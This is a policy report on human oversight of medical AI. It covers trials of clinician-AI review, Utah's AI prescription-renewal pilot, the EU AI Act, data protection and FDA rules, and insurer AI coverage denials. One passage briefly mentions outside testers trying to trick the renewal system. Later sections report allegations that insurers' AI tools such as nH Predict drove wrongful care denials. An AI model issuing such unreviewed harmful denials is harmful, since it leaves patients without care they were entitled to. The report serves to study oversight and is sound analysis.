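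Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a normal result, was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages and the interval cancer counts imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused illness. Longer follow-up could show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

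MASAI tested a whole way of working, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images. The trial is good evidence that more human review isn't always safer, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what would happen without one.

### When clinicians and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was more accurate. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved deciding between options, as much of diagnosis does.

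Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The AI judges 90 patients correctly and the doctor, working alone, judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 74 patients and are right about 72 of those. They disagree on the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the doctor 8 times.

A doctor who always defers to the AI will be right for 90 patients, and one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree will be right for about 85. To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose the correct side in at least 19 of the 26 disagreements. Perfect choices would bring the total to 98, so the doctor could in principle contribute a lot, but it is difficult to know when to overrule the AI.

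*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases in late 2023. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about two points higher than those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

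The Lahore University of Management Sciences describes a later trial in Pakistan, published in *Nature Health*, that had a much more encouraging result. Among 58 physicians, those with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional resources scored 43%. These physicians may have had more to gain because their starting score was low. The result fits with the trial of flawed recommendations, also in Pakistan, because a physician who accepts most of a model's recommendations does well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong. Neither result shows that the physician acts as an independent check.

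*Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from 2018 to 2025 and concludes, contrary to the 2024 meta-analysis, that clinicians with AI outperform both clinicians alone and fully automated systems. This may well be true of some uses, particularly where clinicians have information that the software lacks. But the review is weak grounds for a general rule, because it gives no combined estimate of the effect and excluded studies that dealt only with fully automated AI, which are the ones most likely to show a system doing well alone.

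Whether a clinician's review helps depends on the task and on how well the clinician performs compared with the AI, and both can change. A clinician who improved the output of a 2023 model may make its successor's output worse. The comparison therefore needs to be repeated after each major update, with the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together tested on the same cases.

### Should some decisions go unreviewed?

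Two arguments favour letting AI act without a clinician's approval. First, if the system is right more often than its reviewers and they can't pick out its mistakes, review adds errors as well as cost. Second, where there are too few clinicians, the realistic alternative to an unreviewed decision may be a long wait or no treatment, so the system only has to be better than that.

The main argument for Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, is that care is scarce. According to Fortune (2026), state officials want to reduce costs, prevent gaps in medication and relieve doctors, especially in rural areas. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links failure to take medication to about 125,000 US deaths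 a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford their medicine.

The office also argues that ordinary renewals get less scrutiny than people imagine. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, looking only briefly at recent test results. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the AI to match a careful doctor with the complete record would hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

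But the office accepts that these comparisons have limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's system relies on a text conversation and a record of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. That record won't show that a patient's kidneys have been getting worse, and in chronic disease the safety of a dose often depends on such trends.

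The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full health record or book a free video appointment. One reason was that the list of eligible medicines already excluded those that need routine laboratory tests. The office's other proposals weaken this argument, because they include tests for four drugs on the list. Three drugs against blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) would need current laboratory results before later renewals, and the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

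Utah plans to withdraw physicians' checks in stages. In the table below, the first column on review is based on the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the patient numbers come from the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

| Phase | What a physician reviews | Patients |
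|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 |
| Two | Renewals soon after the system issues them | Next 1,000 |
| Three | A random sample | Later patients |

Accounts of the details differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions for each class of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. If a system makes a harmful renewal in that phase, full review should bring it to a physician soon, while a 10% sample will miss it nine times out of ten.

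Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician in the loop. The published results therefore show how often physicians agreed with the system, but not how safe it would be without them. Besides the 91% agreement on recommended renewals in the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

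This early result is reasonable but weaker than it looks. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer could not see the omission. The 97% figure is also generous because it counts a renewal as passing if either physician approves it. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address some of these problems if its reviewers question patients themselves and follow them afterwards.

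The phases are also small for detecting rare harm. If automatic renewal seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no such injury among the first 250 patients, and about a 29% chance among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. The state's AI office reported on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that there had been no serious incidents after about three months. With so few patients, that result would be likely even if the risk were unacceptable.

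#### Objections and replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the Department of Commerce. They wanted the pilot suspended, and wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. TechTarget reports that they argued that renewing a prescription is itself a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physicians' oversight.

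The Utah Department of Commerce replied that the AI must ask about these same matters and refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The department refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer in April, but it will no longer apply in phase three, when the state will need evidence from the earlier phases instead.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes an article by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, who raises several other concerns. The first is that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic told regulators its AI had matched physicians 99.2% of the time, but in 500 urgent care cases, not in renewals for chronic illness. Supporters can reply that a pilot with full review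 is a sensible way to collect the missing evidence. This is persuasive for phase one if the state waits for enough evidence before moving on.

Mello also points out that an expiring prescription brings patients back to a doctor, who may notice something else, such as overdue cancer screening. Automatic renewal could remove that visit. The state does require patients to see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by video, and patients without a regular doctor would not have had the renewal visit anyway. The objection is stronger for patients who have a doctor but use the service for convenience.

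Accountability is also a problem. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and not to apply the limit to renewals in the pilot. The state later listed changes to clarify liability among its improvements to the pilot.

A system can also change after it has passed its tests, which Mello calls "scope creep". Doctronic has an obvious reason to change its system, because physicians thought that 31% of the cases referred to them didn't need a physician. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This could save many patients a wait. But the newly approved cases would be ones the earlier version had flagged as doubtful, so agreement with that version's approvals is weak evidence that these approvals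 would be right. Requiring full review of these cases again would be a fair condition for the change.

Deliberate misuse is harder to judge from ordinary cases. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses. The AI office concluded that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. A physician who approves renewals based on the same conversation might not detect a false answer either, so the concern about misuse applies to much remote prescribing.

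Utah has approved more pilots without waiting for the final results. A second company, Legion, renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. Its system must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for one. The Utah Department of Commerce states that the agreement doesn't waive liability if a patient is harmed. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI, and the state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 further proposals.

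Scarcity justifies trying automatic renewal for low-risk medicines, particularly for patients who would otherwise run out. It doesn't justify treating a physician's agreement with the AI as proof of safety, or assuming that results for low-risk medicines apply to psychiatric drugs or blood thinners. Before ending case-by-case review, the state should compare outcomes for patients whose prescriptions were renewed automatically with those for similar patients who renewed in the usual way, including how many in each group went without their medicine.

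### What improves review

Health services that keep a reviewer can have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before they have formed a view, an effect known as anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. Answering first therefore made them more independent but no better at recognising errors. It suits tasks where the clinician is at least as accurate as the system, but may do harm where the system is much better.

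A warning about the particular case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 AI-trained physicians were randomly assigned to two groups and worked through six cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models from different families supplied the ratings.

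The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. Physicians may also start to follow the light instead of the recommendation. If all three rating models make the same mistake as the first model, a green light will make the error more convincing. A hospital that adopts this design should test it on such cases in particular.

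Evidence on training is weaker. Twenty hours of general AI training did not protect the physicians in the first Pakistani trial from bad advice. Teaching reviewers a particular tool's known errors, such as those it makes with unusual wording in referral letters, could work better, but none of these trials tested it. A hospital could test this by showing half of its reviewers real examples of the tool's mistakes and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. No one has shown that regular sessions without AI would prevent the kind of decline that the Polish study found, though they would reveal it.

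Selective escalation, where the system refers only some cases to a person or a second reader, has the best evidence from real patients. In MASAI, risk scores directed the second radiologist to a small share of the mammograms, and the results were no worse than when two radiologists read every mammogram. However, the trial used one well-tested system, and a radiologist still read each image. Other systems may be worse at identifying their doubtful cases. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that image models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so a hospital also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

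Planted test cases are better established as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it. The 2013 mammography study showed that researchers can insert known cases into a working clinic, and that reviewers perform worse there than in a laboratory. A hospital that wants to know its reviewers' real detection rate should therefore plant only a few errors in their normal queue. Planting many may make reviewers more alert, which would be welcome, but the measured rate will then overstate how well they detect errors when errors are rare.

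## What human oversight does the law require of health AI?

The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI law require human oversight. Data protection law and US device law instead apply lighter rules where a person is properly involved, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer can change very little. None of the main laws on health AI explicitly requires a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

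### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the tool that ranked the hoarse man's referral, the manufacturer could show the letter beside the rank and specify that the hospital limit the number of rankings per shift.

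The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text, July 2026) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A nurse who knows the tool handles unusual wording badly can decide which letters to open. Monitoring usually needs someone to compare results across many patients.

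Point (b) concerns remaining aware of automation bias. This is a low standard, because even physicians trained in AI can follow flawed advice. A warning in the manual might satisfy its wording, but the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use that word to demand more.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A reviewer has to know, for example, whether "low risk" means a low chance of cancer or only a lower chance than other patients in the queue.

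Point (d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output. In triage, a reversal has to change the patient's appointment as well as their rank. Only the hospital can give staff the authority to use an override button supplied by the manufacturer.

Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or similar control. A safe state is fairly easy to define for a machine that delivers a drug. For a referral queue, it probably means staff sort the letters by hand, which is safe only if the hospital has enough people to do it.

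Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention the reviewer's time or incentives, and it sets no minimum detection rate. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and doesn't apply to a cancer diagnosis.

### What Article 26 adds for hospitals

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training correspond to the knowledge that meaningful oversight requires. "Support" could include time and working tools, but the article doesn't define it. A hospital that gives its reviewer 29 seconds per referral would find it hard to argue that this is enough support, though the article sets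 no minimum review time.

The manufacturer could determine how many reviewers a hospital needs, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions state that a reviewer should read each letter and handle no more than 30 an hour, the hospital must staff the work accordingly. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves the hospital free to arrange its own resources. Manufacturers have little commercial reason to set demanding limits, since a tool that needs five reviewers is harder to sell than one that needs only one.

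Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. This duty could arise if a planted-error test shows that reviewers miss most of the tool's mistakes. Unfortunately, it is less likely to arise at a hospital that never runs the test.

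A hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The hoarse man's cancer was found four months after the ranking. If he complained three months after that, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of the nurse's approval. A longer period would suit cancer referrals better, and the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose gives a regulator grounds to insist on one.

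The Act originally also required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, now requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The stricter duty in Article 26 to use trained overseers applies only to high-risk systems.

### Two routes to high-risk status

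One route to high-risk status, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if device law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale. This generally includes software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. It excludes the simplest devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. The Omnibus also narrowed "safety component" to parts intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts.

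The other route depends on the use. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, the sorting of emergency calls, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A manufacturer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The manufacturer then has to document that assessment and register the system.

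The hoarse man's referral shows that it can be unclear whether software is high-risk. The software ranked outpatient letters, so it probably isn't an emergency triage system. It would more likely be high-risk as a medical device, which depends partly on the purpose the manufacturer states. Software sold to detect likely cancers can therefore be classified differently from software sold to put letters in order, even if hospitals use the two in the same way.

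The European Commission has consulted on draft classification guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe sees legal uncertainty over devices that combine fixed rules with AI. The association wants to know whether the whole device counts as AI or only some of its components.

### The new dates

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The Omnibus postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, neither article binds hospitals or manufacturers.

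| System | When the high-risk duties start |
|---|---|
| Listed use (Annex III), such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs outside assessment (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

When an emergency triage tool is also a medical device, the Omnibus directs its manufacturer to the assessment procedure under device law. However, the article on dates doesn't specify which date applies to a system in both categories. A cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier date.

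The exception for existing systems is wide because, as the European Parliament and Council explain, it covers a type and model of system rather than each copy. If a manufacturer sells its first scan reader of a given model in 2027, a private clinic could buy another copy in 2029 and neither would have to meet the new duties, as long as the design hasn't changed significantly. A public hospital with the same tool may have to comply by August 2030 if it counts as a public authority.

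This could discourage some improvements. If adding a better review screen counted as a significant change in design, the whole system would come under the Act, so a manufacturer might prefer to keep the old screen.

### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices already have their own EU regulations, which require risk management, clinical evidence and, for most diagnostic software, assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers have complained that the AI Act makes them do similar work twice. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations and moving them from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's laws.

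The same question came up in the negotiations over the Omnibus. The political agreement of May 2026 and the final text in July both moved only machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. The final text describes the Act's requirements as complementing product law because they deal with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and the Omnibus lists the articles of the AI Act that those requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 14 but not Article 26. If lawmakers had treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have had to make oversight possible, but hospitals might have lost the explicit duty to provide competent and supported people to do it. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it would not have filled this gap by itself.

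In a partial concession to manufacturers, the European Commission can limit specific requirements of the AI Act where device law gives equivalent protection, as long as the level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two sets of rules. The Omnibus did not settle the separate proposal to revise the device regulations. Medical devices will stay directly under the AI Act unless Parliament and the Council agree to move them.

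### When data protection law treats a person's involvement as real

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow when the decision uses health data. The organisation needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must also have suitable safeguards in place.

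A hospital can avoid these restrictions by involving a person in the decision, so it matters what counts as involvement. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also include decisions about access to health services as an example of those that can affect a person significantly.

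By this standard, the nurse who approved 120 rankings without seeing the letters was probably not meaningfully involved. The nurse may have had the authority to change a rank, but could not consider the most relevant information. A court could therefore treat the rankings as solely automated decisions, even though the hospital's log contains a human approval for each one.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned loans, and courts might treat clinical scores differently because a doctor usually has other information. But if a hospital follows a supplier's triage score in nearly every case, the rules on automated decisions may still apply even if a person gives the final approval.

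The United Kingdom rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes automated predictions about a person's health. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

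The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tight restrictions on significant decisions that use health data. An organisation that takes such a decision automatically must tell the person, let them comment, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commission, a new body, has held the ICO's powers to enforce these rules since 30 September 2026.

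Whether Article 22 applies depends on the reviewer's part in a particular decision, so data protection law addresses the problem of unread letters more directly than Article 14 does. But it does little once the reviewer genuinely takes part. A nurse who reads every letter carefully but misses half of the errors is meaningfully involved, so Article 22 no longer applies.

### Accepted policy in the United Kingdom

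British device law has no counterpart to Article 14. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) has proposed a new framework that covers organisations and professionals as well as products. The device regulator, the MHRA, set up the Commission in September 2025, and the Commission published 44 recommendations a year later.

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses from patients, professionals, companies and others. Respondents broadly agreed that AI should support professionals and not take full responsibility for clinical decisions. Patients and members of the public expected a clinician to check decisions involving AI. Professionals warned about relying too much on AI output, and companies supported keeping a human in the loop.

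They agreed less about how much the rules should change. Among patients and the public, 35% wanted a complete overhaul and 34% significant reform, while most people in the other groups preferred significant reform. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents thought the current framework did not do enough to ensure safety and performance. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't measure opinion in the country as a whole.

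The Health Foundation, a charity, explored the public's views in workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), participants' top priority was accuracy, and they saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The two can conflict when the AI is more accurate than its reviewers. Regulators who want to respect both will need evidence, for each use of AI, that the clinician improves the result.

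The Commission's recommendations rely less on the individual reviewer than many of the responses did. New models would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation if they performed well in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use. Manufacturers and health providers would set out in their contracts who is responsible for each risk control, so that frontline staff aren't left to manage every risk after deployment. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* adds that providers would have to train their staff, and that health departments would publish guidance on what an organisation needs before it adopts AI.

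On 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations, as recorded in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). But acceptance did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) sets out what should follow:

- By December 2026, the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on plans that define in advance how a manufacturer may change an AI device.
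- By spring 2027, it intends to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it, and to publish a detailed timetable for the reforms.
- A working group of regulators and health bodies is to clarify who is responsible for what.

The government has promised new legislation as well as guidance, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). A Health Bill would allow a licensing system for devices, including those that use AI, but Arnold & Porter note that it leaves the details to later regulations. Today, a hospital that ignored the Commission's advice on training would therefore not break any new law, although it might breach existing duties of care.

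The present rules leave a gap for note-writing tools. Under MHRA guidance reported by HTN, software isn't a medical device if its only purpose is to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Oversight of these tools therefore depends largely on the practice and its supplier. One supplier, Accurx, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes every month and that clinicians sign off each note (*'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*).

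### The American test of independent review

The United States has no general federal duty of human oversight for health AI. Instead, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
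- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains the last condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The software or its labelling should describe the intended users and patients and the information the software needs. It should explain in plain language how the software reaches a recommendation and on what evidence, and identify relevant information that is missing for the particular patient. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

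The 2026 revision loosened another part of the test. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense where there really is one right answer, but a single recommendation gives the clinician less reason to stop and compare options.

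Most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised analyse images, so they can't use this exemption, however carefully a radiologist checks their results. The exemption matters more for software that reads records and letters. If the hoarse man's tool didn't show the letter or give reasons, it would fail the test and the FDA could regulate it. If it showed the letter and gave clear reasons, it might qualify, even if the hospital gave its reviewer only 29 seconds per case.

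The test therefore concerns what the product makes possible, not what the clinician does with it. These can differ considerably. For example, clinicians followed biased X-ray models despite seeing explanations. Several US states have gone further for insurers by passing laws on who may refuse coverage.

### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty is in force before the EU's. The duty applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed fields, including healthcare and medical devices, that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

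Businesses that develop such AI, or offer products and services that use it, must have a plan for managing risks and another for protecting users. They must have people manage and supervise the system, and keep documents showing what they have done to make it safe and reliable. As far as technically possible, they must also be able to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to develop it.

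Unlike Article 14, the Act doesn't list what overseers must be able to do, and it has no close equivalent to Article 26's duty to give them the necessary support. A doctor who uses a finished diagnostic tool is generally a "user" under the Act, so most of the duties fall on the business that supplies it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, we can learn more from the law about what suppliers must document than about how well anyone supervises the AI.

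### What would count as proof

The table compares the evidence that each rule's wording points to, and applies the rule to the nurse's 120 approvals.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that would fit | The nurse's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable | Design documents and user tests showing that people can understand, override and stop the system | Count against the manufacturer, because the screen hid the letter |
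| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Not yet applicable | Records of overseers' training, authority and support, plus monitoring results and logs | Weak, because they show only that someone had the task |
| GDPR and UK data protection law | In force | Proof that the reviewer saw the relevant data and could change the decision | Probably fail |
| UK National Commission | Accepted policy | Contracts, training records and data on performance in use | No new legal duty to fail |
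| FDA test | Statute in force, with non-binding guidance | Labelling and screens that show the basis of each recommendation | Irrelevant, but the hidden letter fails the test |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with fines suspended | Supervision arrangements and stored safety documents | Depend on the supplier's plan |

Paperwork alone could satisfy much of what several of these rules require. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes organisations that assume an organisational chart is enough to comply with Article 26. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has any training or has ever changed an output.

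If a hospital plants errors to test its reviewers, the results would be much stronger evidence under Article 26, because they show what the reviewers can do under normal working conditions. The results would also help under data protection law, although a reviewer can be meaningfully involved and still miss many errors. A manufacturer could use similar tests to support a claim under Article 14 that people can oversee its product effectively. The results would matter little for the FDA's exemption, because a product can qualify before any clinician has used it on a patient.

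## What does human review achieve when insurers use AI to decide coverage?

US health insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to refuse prior authorisation requests, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. By their account, software speeds up approvals and people make the refusals. How well this protects patients depends on what those people read before refusing a request and what their employer rewards.

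### A reviewer without a patient

Insurers use AI at two points in coverage decisions. Before treatment, a tool compares the doctor's request and the supporting records with the insurer's rules. After treatment, according to KFF, similar tools compare the patient's care with standards drawn from past claims to help decide whether to pay and how much. A refusal before treatment delays or prevents care, while a refusal afterwards leaves someone else to pay for care the patient has already had.

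The software often handles the easy cases alone. Humata Health, which reviews requests for Medicare in Oklahoma, told CBS News that its system quickly approves those that meet the criteria. Reviewers working with such a system mainly see requests that the software did not approve, so a request's presence in the queue suggests a problem with it. Automation bias could then lead to a wrong refusal even if the software never recommends refusal.

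An insurer's reviewer who doubts an AI output has only the file to check, whereas a treating doctor can examine the patient or ask another question. The reviewer may also never learn what happened after a refusal. Insurers also make a very large number of decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal Medicare programme for older and disabled people, they made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

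The biggest difference between human review at an insurer and in a hospital is the financial incentive. A hospital rarely profits when its nurse approves a wrong triage ranking, but an insurer saves the cost of a treatment it refuses, at least until the untreated patient needs more expensive care. An insurer's reviewer may therefore have enough time and knowledge but lack what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions".

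Insurers reply that somebody has to check for unnecessary care. The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports an estimate that overtreatment costs as much as $100 billion a year. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, says its members answer most requests in less than a day and have dropped prior authorisation for 11% of medical services. Duly Health and Care, a large practice in Illinois, now gets decisions faster through digital links to insurers and needs fewer staff to handle prior authorisation. The Iowa Clinic has seen little improvement and still employs about 30 people for this work.

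Faster decisions benefit patients whose requests would be approved anyway, and software that can only approve requests can't wrongly refuse anyone. The software could also help other patients if insurers used the time it saves to let reviewers spend longer on difficult cases. But insurers could just as easily employ fewer reviewers.

### Cigna's batches and UnitedHealth's predictions

Cigna's PxDx is one of two systems that brought the problem to public attention. It allegedly let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody can open a patient's record in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors' review added only a signature. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members.

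The other is nH Predict, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The news outlet STAT exposed it in November 2023, and a lawsuit was filed that month. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care that patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

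According to the same newsletter, which is critical of insurers, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Even if it applied only to averages, a reviewer who often sided with the patient's doctor would have struggled to meet it.

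The lawsuit is now about UnitedHealth's promise, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but that the judge let them argue that the company broke its contracts by using AI to make those decisions instead. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

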